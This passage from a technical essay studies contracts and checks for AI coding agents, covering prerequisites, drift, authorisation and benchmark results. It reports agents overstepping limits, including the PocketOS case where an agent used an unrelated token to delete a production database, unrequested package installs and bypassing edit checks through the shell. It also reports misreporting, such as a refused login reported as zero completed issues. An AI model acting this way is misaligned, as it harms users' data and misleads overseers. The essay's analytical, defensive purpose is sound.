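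An agent that does nothing also satisfies all four clauses, because it never triggers them. The contract therefore also needs to define which results are acceptable.

### Accepting more than one outcome

Song's method, Agentic Behavior Engineering, includes acceptable results in the contract itself. It has five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G):

- **C** is the context, including the caller's authority and the required evidence.
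- **I** is the set of requests that the contract covers.
- **A** is the class of acceptable outcomes.
- **V** is the procedure that grades a run.
- **G** sets limits on matters such as time, cost and the number of tool calls.

For the deployment, A would include a confirmed new version and several ways of stopping properly. Song distinguishes three ways of stopping. An agent abstains when evidence is missing and it says so, escalates when an accountable person should decide, and clarifies when the request is ambiguous. In the deployment contract, stopping because the build is missing is an abstention, referring the task to someone with access is an escalation, and asking which project to use is a clarification. Recording them separately helps with repairs, because a run of abstentions may indicate a broken tool, while frequent clarifications may mean that users don't know what to include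 in a request.

If abstention is accepted, an agent could pass by always stopping. Song therefore has a separate category for avoidable abstentions, in which the agent stopped although it had the evidence and authority to continue. An example would be an agent that asks for the project's name after the user has given it.

The grading procedure returns Pass, Fail or Indeterminate. It combines checks by program with judgements by a model, and a run passes only if it satisfies both. Indeterminate means the grader could not reach a conclusion, which counts as a failure for rules about safety or abstention. For rules about quality, Song leaves indeterminate runs out of the pass rate and reports them separately.

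Song demonstrates the rule on missing evidence with a small program that uses no language model. The program must allocate 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the record for the other is missing. A version with a common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that follows the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the missing site. When the record exists and shows zero, both versions correctly report the shortage.

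Song also keeps tool names out of the contract. The contract would require a confirmed account, and a separate file would specify which command confirms it. A developer can then replace the deployment tool without changing the requirement. However, a reader needs both documents to see exactly what the checker accepts.

### Recovery and probability

Bhardwaj's contracts contain preconditions, rules about the agent's state, rules about its actions, and recovery steps. Each rule about state or actions is either hard, so that a single violation breaks the contract, or soft, so that the agent may break it briefly and recover.

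Bhardwaj then defines what it means for an agent to satisfy the contract in a run of T steps, provided that the preconditions hold at the start. The definition has three parameters:

- **p** is the minimum probability that the guarantee holds.
- **δ** is the share of soft rules that the agent may break at any step without needing to recover.
- **k** is the number of steps it has to recover after breaking more than that.

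With probability at least p, every hard rule must hold at every step. Also with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that hold falls below 1 − δ, it must return to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose a contract has ten soft rules, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If the agent breaks two soft rules at once, it has three steps to get back to breaking at most one. But it can break the same rule throughout the run and still satisfy the contract, because following nine of the ten rules is enough. Any clause that matters by itself should therefore be hard. This certainly applies to D2 and D3, because a later correction can't undo a deployment to the wrong project.

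Bhardwaj argues for recovery with a calculation. If an agent follows all the rules at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it completes 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The agent still breaks a rule in about 63% of runs, and the improvement is worthwhile only where a repaired violation does little harm.

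Bhardwaj also argues that contracts limit drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its specification. The paper's drift score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a reference. The theorem models drift D with the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where α is the rate at which drift grows, γ is the strength of the contract's correction, and σ dW is random noise. Growth and correction balance at D = α/γ, so drift settles around that value. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.2, for example, average drift settles at 0.1.

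This result follows from the equation, which describes a standard random process (the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process). But the equation itself assumes that the contract pulls the agent back, that the pull grows in proportion to the drift, and that α and γ stay constant. The condition γ > α also guarantees very little, because it only keeps average drift below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 anyway.

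Bhardwaj's experiments, in which models gave financial advice, fit the theory poorly. Under the equation, average drift should change fastest at the start and then level off. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12, and the other three models also drifted more in the second half. Bhardwaj takes the results as support for the theorem because drift stayed below an alert threshold. But the sessions ended while drift was still rising, and Bhardwaj did not measure drift without contracts, so the experiments cannot show that contracts limited it.

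In another experiment, removing the recovery step left average drift unchanged to three decimal places for all four models, although it should have weakened the correction and increased drift. Removing every rule also left average drift unchanged, even though the score is defined partly by broken rules. The paper is inconsistent about whether it scores responses before or after correction, which might explain some of this. Either way, the results don't show that recovery reduced drift.

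The main comparison has a similar problem. Agents with contracts broke an average of 6.15 soft rules per session, while agents without them broke 0.10. Bhardwaj argues that contracts revealed violations that were otherwise invisible. But according to the paper, the same evaluator checked the sessions without contracts, so it should have found those violations there too. The contracts may have made behaviour worse, or the two evaluations may have differed. Compliance with hard rules rose slightly, from 96.1% to 97.3% on average, with a statistically clear gain in two of the seven models.

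It is still useful for a contract to distinguish hard rules from soft ones and to set a deadline for recovery, since neither depends on the drift theorem.

### What explicit contracts changed in an experiment

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether writing out the requirements helps coding agents. The agents received ten tasks in a TypeScript application of about 600 lines, such as fixing a bug, adding missing tests or correcting the documentation. In one condition, the agent received an ordinary request like one a competent colleague might write. In another, it received the same task as a contract that listed the goal, the files and commands it could use, the forbidden actions, the acceptance criteria and the evidence to include in its report.

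The study had 64 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sixty of them formed 30 matched pairs that compared the two conditions, and the other four used a contract with a fixed report template. According to hidden tests and other automatic checks, every run completed its task correctly and no agent changed a file outside its permitted set.

The contracts did change the reports. Three model reviewers, who did not know which condition a run came from, rated from 1 to 5 how well each report supported its claims. The average rose from 3.90 to 4.73. The rating was higher in 22 of the 30 pairs and lower in none. The share of reports that listed changed files and reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. The contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%.

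Only 70% of the reports under the ordinary contract included the required list of commands the agent had run. All four runs with the template included this list, which suggests that a fixed place for each item may help, but four runs are too few to be confident.

Schmalbach concludes that contracts made the work easier to review without making it more correct. The claim about ease of review needs some caution, because the contracts required the kind of evidence that the reviewers then rated. The reviewers were also models from the same family as the agents, so their ratings may not match those of human developers. There was no statistically clear increase in how often reviewers accepted the work.

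The study can't show whether contracts prevent bad conduct, because the agents given ordinary requests also made no forbidden changes. Harder tasks, or tasks that tempt an agent to exceed its permissions, might give a different result. The contracts were also just instructions to the agent, with no gate to block a call that broke them.

More evidence in a report doesn't make the report true. One agent working from an ordinary request correctly reported that all 29 tests passed, but said that four of them had failed before, when only two had. Two of the three reviewers noticed. A program could have caught the error by comparing the number with the output of the earlier test run.

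## Checking prerequisites before an action

The first clause of the deployment contract, D1, blocks the deploy command unless the command-line tool is a suitable version and the build is up to date. A missing tool usually produces an error message, but an old build uploads normally and leaves outdated code on the staging server.

### Four kinds of prerequisite

| Kind | Failure it targets | Cheap test | Evidence to record |
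|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: the machine has the right tool and version | The agent improvises around a missing tool, or an old version behaves differently | Run the tool's version command | The command, its output and its exit status |
| Knowledge: the agent has read the file or reproduced the fault | The agent edits on a guess | Search the trace for a read of the file or a failing test | The file's path and content hash, or the test's output |
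| Order: an earlier step succeeded | The agent deploys after a failed build, or without building | Find the latest build result | The build's position in the trace and its exit status |
| Freshness: what the agent checked has not changed | The agent deploys a newer revision than the one the user approved | Compare the current revision or hash with the recorded one | Both values and the time of the comparison |

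A content hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, so if the file changes, its hash almost certainly changes too. A step can pass one test and fail another. For example, an hour-old build passes the order test but fails the freshness test if the source has changed since the build ran.

A harness can build the knowledge and freshness tests into its editing tools. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. It enforces the read-before-edit rule within each session and uses a content hash to detect changes made by other programs. They kept this check the same in all their experiments, so they did not measure its effect.

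The check has two gaps. Only the dedicated file tools enforce it, so an agent that edits through the shell bypasses it. A file also counts as read for the whole session, but some configurations of the harness replace old tool outputs with short stubs to save space. An agent can then pass the check even though the file's text is no longer in its prompt. The harness offered a tool for recovering the removed text, but the models rarely used it.

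It can be hard to tell from a log of shell commands when an agent first changed a file. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) looked for cases where an agent ran the same read-only command just before and just after a suspected edit. Agents seldom do this, so the method misses an unknown number of edits. In a separate trial on twelve tasks, the researchers hashed every Python file before and after each action, which gives much better evidence of what each action changed.

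An agent can be misled by a file it has read, and checking that it read the file would not catch this failure. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested projects whose instructions for agents conflicted with the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the instructions, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from about 4% to 91%, and the rewrites stopped.

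### What ECLoop requires before an edit

Requiring an agent to read a file before editing it is often not enough, because a function can look wrong until the agent sees the code that calls it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a program that sits between the agent and the repository and sets requirements for each task. ECLoop always allows reads, searches and diagnostic commands, and restricts only edits to source code and the submission of the finished patch.

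It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the repository, then lists what the agent should observe before each type of action. An item may describe a role, such as "the callers of the edited function", without naming specific functions.
2. Ordinary program analysis finds the functions and classes that fill those roles. ECLoop drops any item that it cannot turn into something checkable.
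3. As the agent works, ECLoop converts each command and its output into events, such as "viewed these lines of this file". It matches the events against the list and adds the unmet items to the model's prompt.
4. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, ECLoop checks the items that apply to that action. If any are unmet, it holds the action and tells the agent what is missing.

Each item has the form φ = ⟨b, v, R, sat⟩. Here b is the type of action, v is the function or other part of the program concerned, R is the pattern of events that counts as evidence, and sat is 1 if the trace contains that pattern and 0 otherwise. If C is the current list and Z is the evidence so far, the gap for a proposed action a is

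U(a) = {φ ∈ C : φ applies to a and sat(Z) = 0}

and the action may proceed when U(a) is empty.

Suppose an agent tries to edit a function called `parse_date`. ECLoop can look up the function's callers only at this point, and it finds `load_invoice` and `import_csv`. If the agent has viewed only `load_invoice`, the gap contains `import_csv`, and ECLoop holds the edit until the agent views it.

The evidence is "sufficient" when every item on the list has a matching event. A matching event does not show that the agent understood what it read, and misreading was a large part of the problem in Zhao and colleagues' study of failed runs. The list can also be incomplete, especially when the bug report is vague.

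ECLoop holds an action until the required observations have been made, but after three holds on the same target it lets the action through and records the unmet items. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues claim therefore applies only up to that limit. The paper is also inconsistent about what judges the evidence. The method section describes fixed checks that use no language model, while the limitations section attributes the assessment of the gap to the same model that drives the agent. If a model is involved, it may miss the same things the agent misses.

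### ECLoop's effect on success and cost

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real GitHub issues with hidden tests. They ran each of two models in both a minimal research agent and Codex CLI.

| Agent and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −10.2% |
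| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.1% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.3% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.5% |

All four improvements are statistically significant. Costs fell even after counting the extra model call that writes the list, probably because the agents spent less time on unproductive edits.

Some of the individual gains and losses are probably due to chance, since each figure comes from one run per task. Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the three-hold limit, which eventually lets an unsupported edit through. The limit can't fully explain the losses, because an agent without ECLoop could have made the same edit immediately.

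Both holding the action and telling the agent what is missing seem to help. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system, 58 without the holds and 63 without the guidance. Asking the model to review and revise its own finished patch slightly reduced success on the full benchmark. The study did not compare ECLoop with a fixed rule, such as "view every caller before editing a function". A fixed rule would be much simpler, so it would be useful to know how much the task-specific lists improve on one.

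### Acting without reading, and changing the environment

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep or fall short on small, precisely defined tasks in Python repositories. It tested three open-source agents (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno) with three models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the range across all ten combinations, with Claude Code's rate in brackets.

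| Task type | Read the wrong set of files | Changed the environment unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function | 21.7–33.3% (23.0%) | 0–10.0% (9.8%) |
| Delete files or move code | 18.5–67.5% (18.5%) | 1.0–15.5% (11.0%) |
| Run or test a function | 51.0–98.5% (73.5%) | 0.5–53.0% (28.0%) |

The rate for writing functions is an average over three kinds of task, two of which need no other files. When the function depended on other files, the open-source agents read the wrong set in 65% to 100% of runs.

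The benchmark counts an agent as reading the "wrong set" if it misses a required file or opens one outside the list, so the 98.5% figure doesn't show how often agents failed to read what they needed. In one example, an agent clearly read too little, moving a function after reading only two of the five relevant files. But an agent that explored more widely, as ECLoop often requires, could also score badly.

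The environment measure covers actions such as installing packages or changing system settings. In one run, the user asked OpenHands to complete a single function. It did so, but also installed the Pygments package, installed the repository itself as a package, edited a test file and ran Git commands that changed the repository's state. Do and colleagues had installed the required libraries in advance, so many of the installations in the study were probably unnecessary.

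The environment rates are less certain than the reading rates. A language model assigned both labels, and Do and colleagues compared its labels with human annotators' labels on 200 runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.85 for reading but −0.01 for the environment, even though the environment labels matched in 92.5% of cases. They attribute the low kappa to the rarity of violations, since two raters who almost always answer "no" will usually agree by chance. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison still provides little evidence that the model can recognise a violation.

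The harness also made a difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands changed the environment unnecessarily in 67% of testing tasks, compared with 19% for smolagents. OpenHands had a terminal and smolagents did not, which may explain much of the gap.

The proposed remedy, CODE-KIT, combines written rules with five narrow tools. One lists the local files that a file imports, another finds the files that refer to a function, and a third replaces the body of one function without changing the rest of the file. A second model chooses which rules and tools to give the agent for each task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of runs with the wrong set of files fell from 52.2% to 20.7% for smolagents and from 59.9% to 43.5% for OpenHands. Part of this drop may come from fewer unnecessary reads. The import tool lists only direct imports, so an agent that treats its output as complete can miss indirectly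 imported files.

CODE-KIT had less effect on environment changes. The rate fell from 26.2% to 16.4% for OpenHands but rose from 6.5% to 7.4% for smolagents. The written rules alone lowered the OpenHands rate almost as far, to 17.6%. None of the five tools restricts installation, and OpenHands kept its ordinary terminal, so a contract that forbids unrequested installation needs a check on installation itself.

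### When the deployment tool is missing

Suppose the agent runs a tool's version command and the shell returns "command not found". This shows that the shell could not find a program with that name, but the tool may still be in the project's own dependency folder. The agent can look there before concluding that the tool is missing.

| Response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use a suitable copy from the project's dependencies | Acceptable | The project already includes the tool |
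| Propose an exact installation command and ask | Acceptable | The user decides whether to change the machine |
| Use another deployment route that the project's instructions permit | Acceptable | The same checks on the account and target still apply |
| Stop and report that the deployment did not happen | Acceptable | The report is true and the user can fix the problem |
| Install the tool for the whole machine without asking | Failure | The user asked for a deployment, and other projects may need a different version |
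| Use a package runner that downloads the tool temporarily | Failure | This still runs new software that nobody approved |
| Call the hosting service directly with the saved login | Failure | This avoids the checks on the deploy command |

An agent that installs missing packages on its own can guess the wrong package name, and many packages run scripts with the user's permissions during installation. But stopping for every missing package would be annoying, and some developers would expect the agent to install whatever it needs. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent install the dependencies that the project already declares, inside the project's folder, and require approval for anything else. A team that runs its agents in disposable containers could be more permissive.

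D1 doesn't enforce this compromise. An agent can satisfy D1 by silently installing the tool and then deploying, because a suitable version is present when it requests the deploy command. The contract also needs the clause that allows an installation only after the user approves it, limited here to software outside the declared dependencies.

A gate can detect common installation commands but may miss a setup script that installs something indirectly. Comparing the installed packages before and after the run can reveal such installations, but only after they have happened. If the user approves the installation, the agent should run the version command again afterwards, since a successful installation may still provide the wrong version.

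### Prerequisites that expire

Some tool results stay usable only for a short time and only if they are unchanged. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such a result an observation contract. Its main example is a signed web address that gives temporary access to a file in cloud storage. The storage service rejects the address if it has expired or if any part covered by the signature has changed.

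Wang and colleagues write the contract as C = (o, t₀, τ, π), where o is the address, t₀ is the time of issue, τ is its lifetime and π is a test of whether a copy is exact. Using the copy o′ at time t′ satisfies the contract if

t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ and π(o′) = 1.

Suppose the hosting service issues an upload address that lasts 15 minutes, and the agent then spends 20 minutes building the application. The address expires before the build finishes, so the agent has to request another. Building first and then requesting the address would have avoided this. A new address will also fail if a library rewrites its special characters or the agent cuts off the end, because the service rejects any altered address.

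The benchmark has 33 tasks with a simulated clock, and a program checks the requests the agent sent. Each of 38 models attempted every task three times. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5 scored 70.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 48.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 74.8%. Newer models have been released since and may score differently.

Telling the model what went wrong helped little. When GPT-5.1 retried 42 of its failed attempts, it succeeded in 8 with a correct hint, 6 with no hint and 5 with a misleading one. These differences could be due to chance. The recoveries with correct hints mostly involved altered or incorrect data, not missed deadlines. Wang and colleagues suggest giving software a machine-readable expiry time. A harness could go further by storing the address and letting the model refer to it by a short name, so the model never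 has to copy it.

Approvals can become outdated too. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a system at their design-software company, MewDesign, that treats each approval as a single-use receipt for one exact version of the code. The receipt is valid only if a trusted person issued it for this action and target, it has neither expired nor been used, and

approved version = current version.

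Any new commit makes the receipt invalid, even if the branch and the pull request stay the same. Test results follow the same rule.

In one case, the system deployed an approved version to the test environment and verified it at 14:16. At 14:59, a review led to a new commit, which invalidated the approval and the test evidence. The team's process opened a replacement pull request. At 15:56, the reviewing agent found that the pull request's automatic checks had passed, but for an earlier version of the code, so the agent stopped.

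This is one episode from a company's report on its own product. Pang and colleagues did not compare the system with another way of working or estimate how often it catches outdated approvals. Some of the system's restrictions are only written instructions to the agents. But the version rule is simple to copy, because Git already gives every commit an identifier.

### Checks that are too strict

A check can also stop work that should continue. If an agent has to reread a file before every edit, it uses tokens on text it already has. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reusing earlier content if the file is unchanged, but not relying on a search snippet when editing. A content hash makes it easy to check whether the file has changed, but the agent can reuse the earlier content only if it is still in the model's prompt.

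Requiring exact wording can also cause delays. In the MewDesign case, someone replied at 05:59 with the approval phrase and some additional text. The system required the phrase alone, so work did not begin until an exact reply arrived at 08:03. Waiting was sensible if the extra text added a condition, but a clarifying question might have saved two hours.

Binding approval to an exact commit has a similar drawback, since correcting a typo in the documentation cancels the approval. A team could instead bind the approval to a hash of only the files that affect the application. That would avoid some repeat approvals, but someone would have to keep the list of files correct, and if a configuration file were missing from the list, an unapproved change to it could get through.

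Other conditions may be impossible to meet. For example, an agent might be unable to reproduce a fault that occurs only with a customer's private data. ECLoop's three-hold limit prevents an endless loop in such cases. The limit is reasonable for edits that Git can undo, but it would be a poor choice for a deployment, where the agent should stop after repeated refusals and ask the user to resolve the missing condition.

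### The gap between a check and the action

A condition can also change after a correct check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, an agent confirms that the latest commit is the approved one, a colleague then adds another commit, and the agent deploys "the latest version", which now includes code that nobody approved.

Language models lengthen the gap between a check and the action that depends on it, because they need time to read the result of one call and write the next. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in web-browsing agents, where a page can change while the model is choosing what to click. It proposes checking again for relevant changes immediately before the action, which makes an unnoticed change less likely but still possible.

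Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. They judged by hand that 56 of them relied on something that could change between two tool calls. A badly timed change could make an agent fail on those tasks, though this doesn't mean that it would fail often. When they merged pairs of calls into single tools in a Slack environment, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

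Finding the risky pairs automatically was harder. Lilienthal and Hong asked GPT-4o to identify them from the tools' descriptions, but the resulting monitor detected only 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned itself. Rewriting the user's requests to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. For a deployment tool with a few important commands, it is more practical for the contract's author to list the pairs by hand.

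The harness can run D1's checks itself when the agent requests the deploy command, then run the command immediately. This removes the model's thinking time from the gap between the checks and the command, but another program could still interfere during that gap. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their approval check still has a race of this kind.

Sometimes the action can include the condition. If the deploy command names the approved commit instead of "the latest version", a colleague's new commit cannot change what the agent deploys. For shared settings, some services require the caller to supply the current version tag, and reject the update if someone else has changed the settings since the caller read them. The service checks the tag as part of the update, so the agent does not have to rely on an earlier check.

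## Checking authentication and authorisation

Clause D2 of the deployment contract requires the active account to have permission to deploy to the target project. To check this properly, the contract's author has to answer four questions in order.

| Question | Evidence for the deployment | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a valid login? | The hosting service accepts an authenticated request | The login may belong to the wrong account |
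| Whose login is it? | An account query made with the same login settings as the deploy command | The account may have no access to this project |
| Does it cover this action and target? | The project's permission list and any limits on the login itself | The login may allow much more than the user wants |
| Did the user permit this use? | The user's messages and written project instructions | The agent may misread an ambiguous request |

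The first two questions are about authentication and the last two about authorisation. A successful login answers only the first question, so the earlier login clause would let an agent deploy from the `personal` account.

An account query answers the second question only if it uses the same login as the deployment. Many command-line tools use a token from an environment variable, if one is set, instead of the saved login. If the agent sets that variable for the deployment but not for the query, the query describes the wrong account.

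Answering the third question requires evidence about both the account and the token. An account may have permission to deploy while the token the agent holds for it is read-only. Evidence from the hosting service can't settle the fourth question. If `web-team` is allowed to deploy to both staging and production, the service will accept either deployment, even though the user asked only for staging.

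A request also permits the ordinary steps it requires. Someone who asks for a deployment has agreed to uploading the build and restarting the application, but not to deleting stored data. The contract can list the steps that each type of request includes, so the agent doesn't have to ask about every one.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account from the following day.

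The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway), which nobody had asked it to do. To delete the volume, it looked for an API token, a string that gives access to whoever presents it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request with this token, and the deletion took nine seconds.

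The volume contained production data, and its backups appeared to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive said it took 30 minutes once the two made contact.

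Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like a request from any deployment script. The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment. He concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious.

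A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Custom domains usually belong to the production site, so a token for managing them would probably need access to production, where the database was. To prevent the deletion, the token would also have needed a limit on operations, such as permission to change domains but not storage. Abdelwahab mentions such detailed permissions only for third-party applications that users connect to Railway.

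### Which clauses would have applied

The token was valid, it came from the company's own account, and Railway allowed it to delete the volume. The deletion therefore passed the first three questions and failed only the fourth. A check of only the active account would have allowed the deletion.

| What the agent did | Check | What a clause could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Continued after the credential mismatch | Authentication | Stop and report which login failed |
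| Took a token from an unrelated file | Authentication | Use only credentials assigned to the task |
| Decided to delete a volume | Authorisation | Get the user's approval for this deletion |
| Did not look up which environments used the volume | Prerequisite | Confirm what the volume contains and what depends on it |
| Sent the request directly to the API | Authorisation | Apply the same checks to every route to the service |

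D2 would not have stopped the deletion, because its trigger is the deploy command. The contract needs an authorisation clause that applies to every call that changes something at the hosting service. It also needs a clause on where credentials come from:

- **Trigger:** the agent requests a call that uses a credential.
- **Condition:** the user or the project's instructions assigned that credential to this kind of task.
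- **Evidence:** the credential matches an entry in a list that the agent cannot edit.
- **Exception:** the user supplies another credential for this purpose during the run.
- **Consequence:** the harness refuses the call, and the agent reports what access is missing.

This clause is hard to enforce completely. A shell command can read a token from a file and use it without printing it, so the token may never appear in the trace. A gate could look for commands that read known credential files, but it would miss unlisted ones. Removing unneeded tokens from the machine is more reliable.

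Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so the answer doesn't show that the agent understood what it had done. The trace is better evidence because it would show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it.

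### A refused login reported as zero

An agent can also respond badly to a refusal without using anyone else's credentials. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark task in which GPT-5.1 Codex had to get completed issues from the issue tracker Plane, put them in a report, and upload it to cloud storage.

The agent had tools for this that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services. These tools would have handled the login. Instead, the agent wrote its own web requests, which the tracker rejected with "403 Forbidden". It spent over 60% of its 83 steps on these errors, wrong workspace names and empty responses. It then wrote a script that reported "0 completed issues", and all six of the task's tests failed.

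The agent did not know how many issues were complete, because it could not read them. In Song's terms, it reported a failed lookup as an empty one. A manager who saw the report might conclude that the team had finished nothing all week. The PocketOS agent also had an access problem, and it responded by finding more access. Both agents would have avoided their errors if they had stopped to report the problem.

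An error code does not always show that a login is the problem. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which two services received requests without a key. One returned error 400, which normally means a badly formed request, and the other returned 401, the usual code for missing authentication. A checker should therefore treat any error as a failed lookup. Some services return an empty list to an account that lacks access, so an agent should confirm that it can see the project before it reports a count of zero.

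In a case like PocketOS, the check should establish whether someone assigned the credential to the task. A ban on reading configuration files would be too broad. The APEX-SWE tasks required agents to read their credentials from environment variables, and agents read the environment's configuration files before starting in 70.5% of the successful runs on this type of task.

### What to do when a service refuses the login

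An agent whose login is refused should stop the work that depends on it, say what access is missing, and ask the user how to proceed. For the deployment, a good message would be:

"The hosting service refused the `web-team` login when I tried to deploy to `shop-staging` (error 403). I have not deployed anything. Could you log in with an account that can deploy to this project, or tell me who can?"

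From this, the user knows which account failed, what it was being used to do and what state the project is in. If the agent only wrote "I ran into an authentication issue", the user would have to find all of this out.

Some further attempts are reasonable. The agent can repeat a read-only request that timed out, correct a misspelt project name, or use the project's login tool. It can also finish work that doesn't need the login, such as building the application. It shouldn't try other accounts until one works, even if they all belong to the same user, because the user may keep them separate for a reason.

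A coding agent shouldn't silently replace a real service with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. Mocks are normal in tests, and an agent without access to a payment service could reasonably use one to continue developing. But it might then report that payments work when it has only tested the mock. It should say that it used a mock and hasn't tested the connection to the real service.

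A contract can use the trace to check part of how an agent handles a refused login. The next call to the same service should use the same credential or one the user has since supplied, which is easy to check when the credentials have names. If the agent creates a mock after the refusal, it must mention the mock in its report. Checking this probably requires a model or a person, because an agent can write a mock in many ways.

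### Making the user's words the only source of permission

The fourth question is the hardest to check with a program, because it depends on what the user meant. In *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model plans the work without access to tools, while a smaller model, the executor, has the tools and decides what the user has authorised.

Each step works as follows:

1. The planner submits a short contract. It states a goal in at most 100 words, quotes the user exactly, lists the network hosts and folders the step may use, and says how to handle errors. It may not contain commands.
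2. A program checks that the quotation really appears in the user's messages and that the requested limits are no wider than the configured ones.
3. The executor compares the goal with the user's words. It then writes at most one tool call, which carries out only the part that the user's words support.
4. The tool's output goes to the planner, which proposes the next step. The executor sees only the size of the output and whether the call succeeded.

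The executor's instructions state that the user's messages are "the only source of authorization". The executor never receives project files or tool output, so a sentence in a file cannot grant it permission directly. The sentence can still influence the executor through the planner, which reads those files and writes the goal.

In the PocketOS case, the planner would have needed a quotation from the user that supported deleting a volume. According to Crane, none existed. The planner could still have quoted a real request to fix staging and claimed that the deletion was part of it. The program would have accepted this quotation, and the executor would have had to decide whether it justified the deletion.

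Wang and colleagues compared this arrangement with two kinds of reviewer. In both cases, the planner writes the command and the smaller model approves or refuses it as a whole. One reviewer receives only the user's messages, the command and a record of earlier calls. The other also receives the planner's goal and quotation. The tests used 96 requests from AmPermBench, a benchmark of ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files.

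Many runs stopped because the requests used a term that appeared nowhere in the environment. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with the term explained:

| Arrangement | Completed safely | Changed something unauthorised | Left unfinished | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tools, no check | 21 | 14 | 61 | 25 s |
| Reviewer sees the command | 32 | 25 | 39 | 74 s |
| Reviewer also sees goal and quotation | 19 | 18 | 59 | 105 s |
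| Intent contract with executor | 35 | 29 | 32 | 210 s |

Agents working under intent contracts completed the most requests safely but also made the most unauthorised changes, mainly because they acted more often. In all four arrangements, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything included an unauthorised change. With the original wording, the reviewer that saw the goal and quotation allowed only two unauthorised changes, compared with ten under intent contracts, but it left 87 of the 96 requests unfinished.

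Every unauthorised change in the repeated tests affected the wrong target and followed a request about a range of tickets. If a user asks to cancel "my stale jobs" in a range, the planner has to decide which jobs are stale and belong to that user. The executor could not check this decision because it had no access to the environment. An instruction to decline when unsure made almost no difference, with 30 unauthorised changes with it and 29 without, because the executor has no reason to be unsure when it receives a precise list, even if the jobs on it are wrong.

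A contract can reduce this problem by requiring a lookup. For example, before the agent cancels a job, the harness could look up the job's owner and status and compare them with the request. Wang and colleagues note that their design has a point where such a check could run, but they did not test one. For the deployment, the harness would look up the project's identifier from the name the user gave. Asking the user to choose a project belongs instead to the check on required user input.

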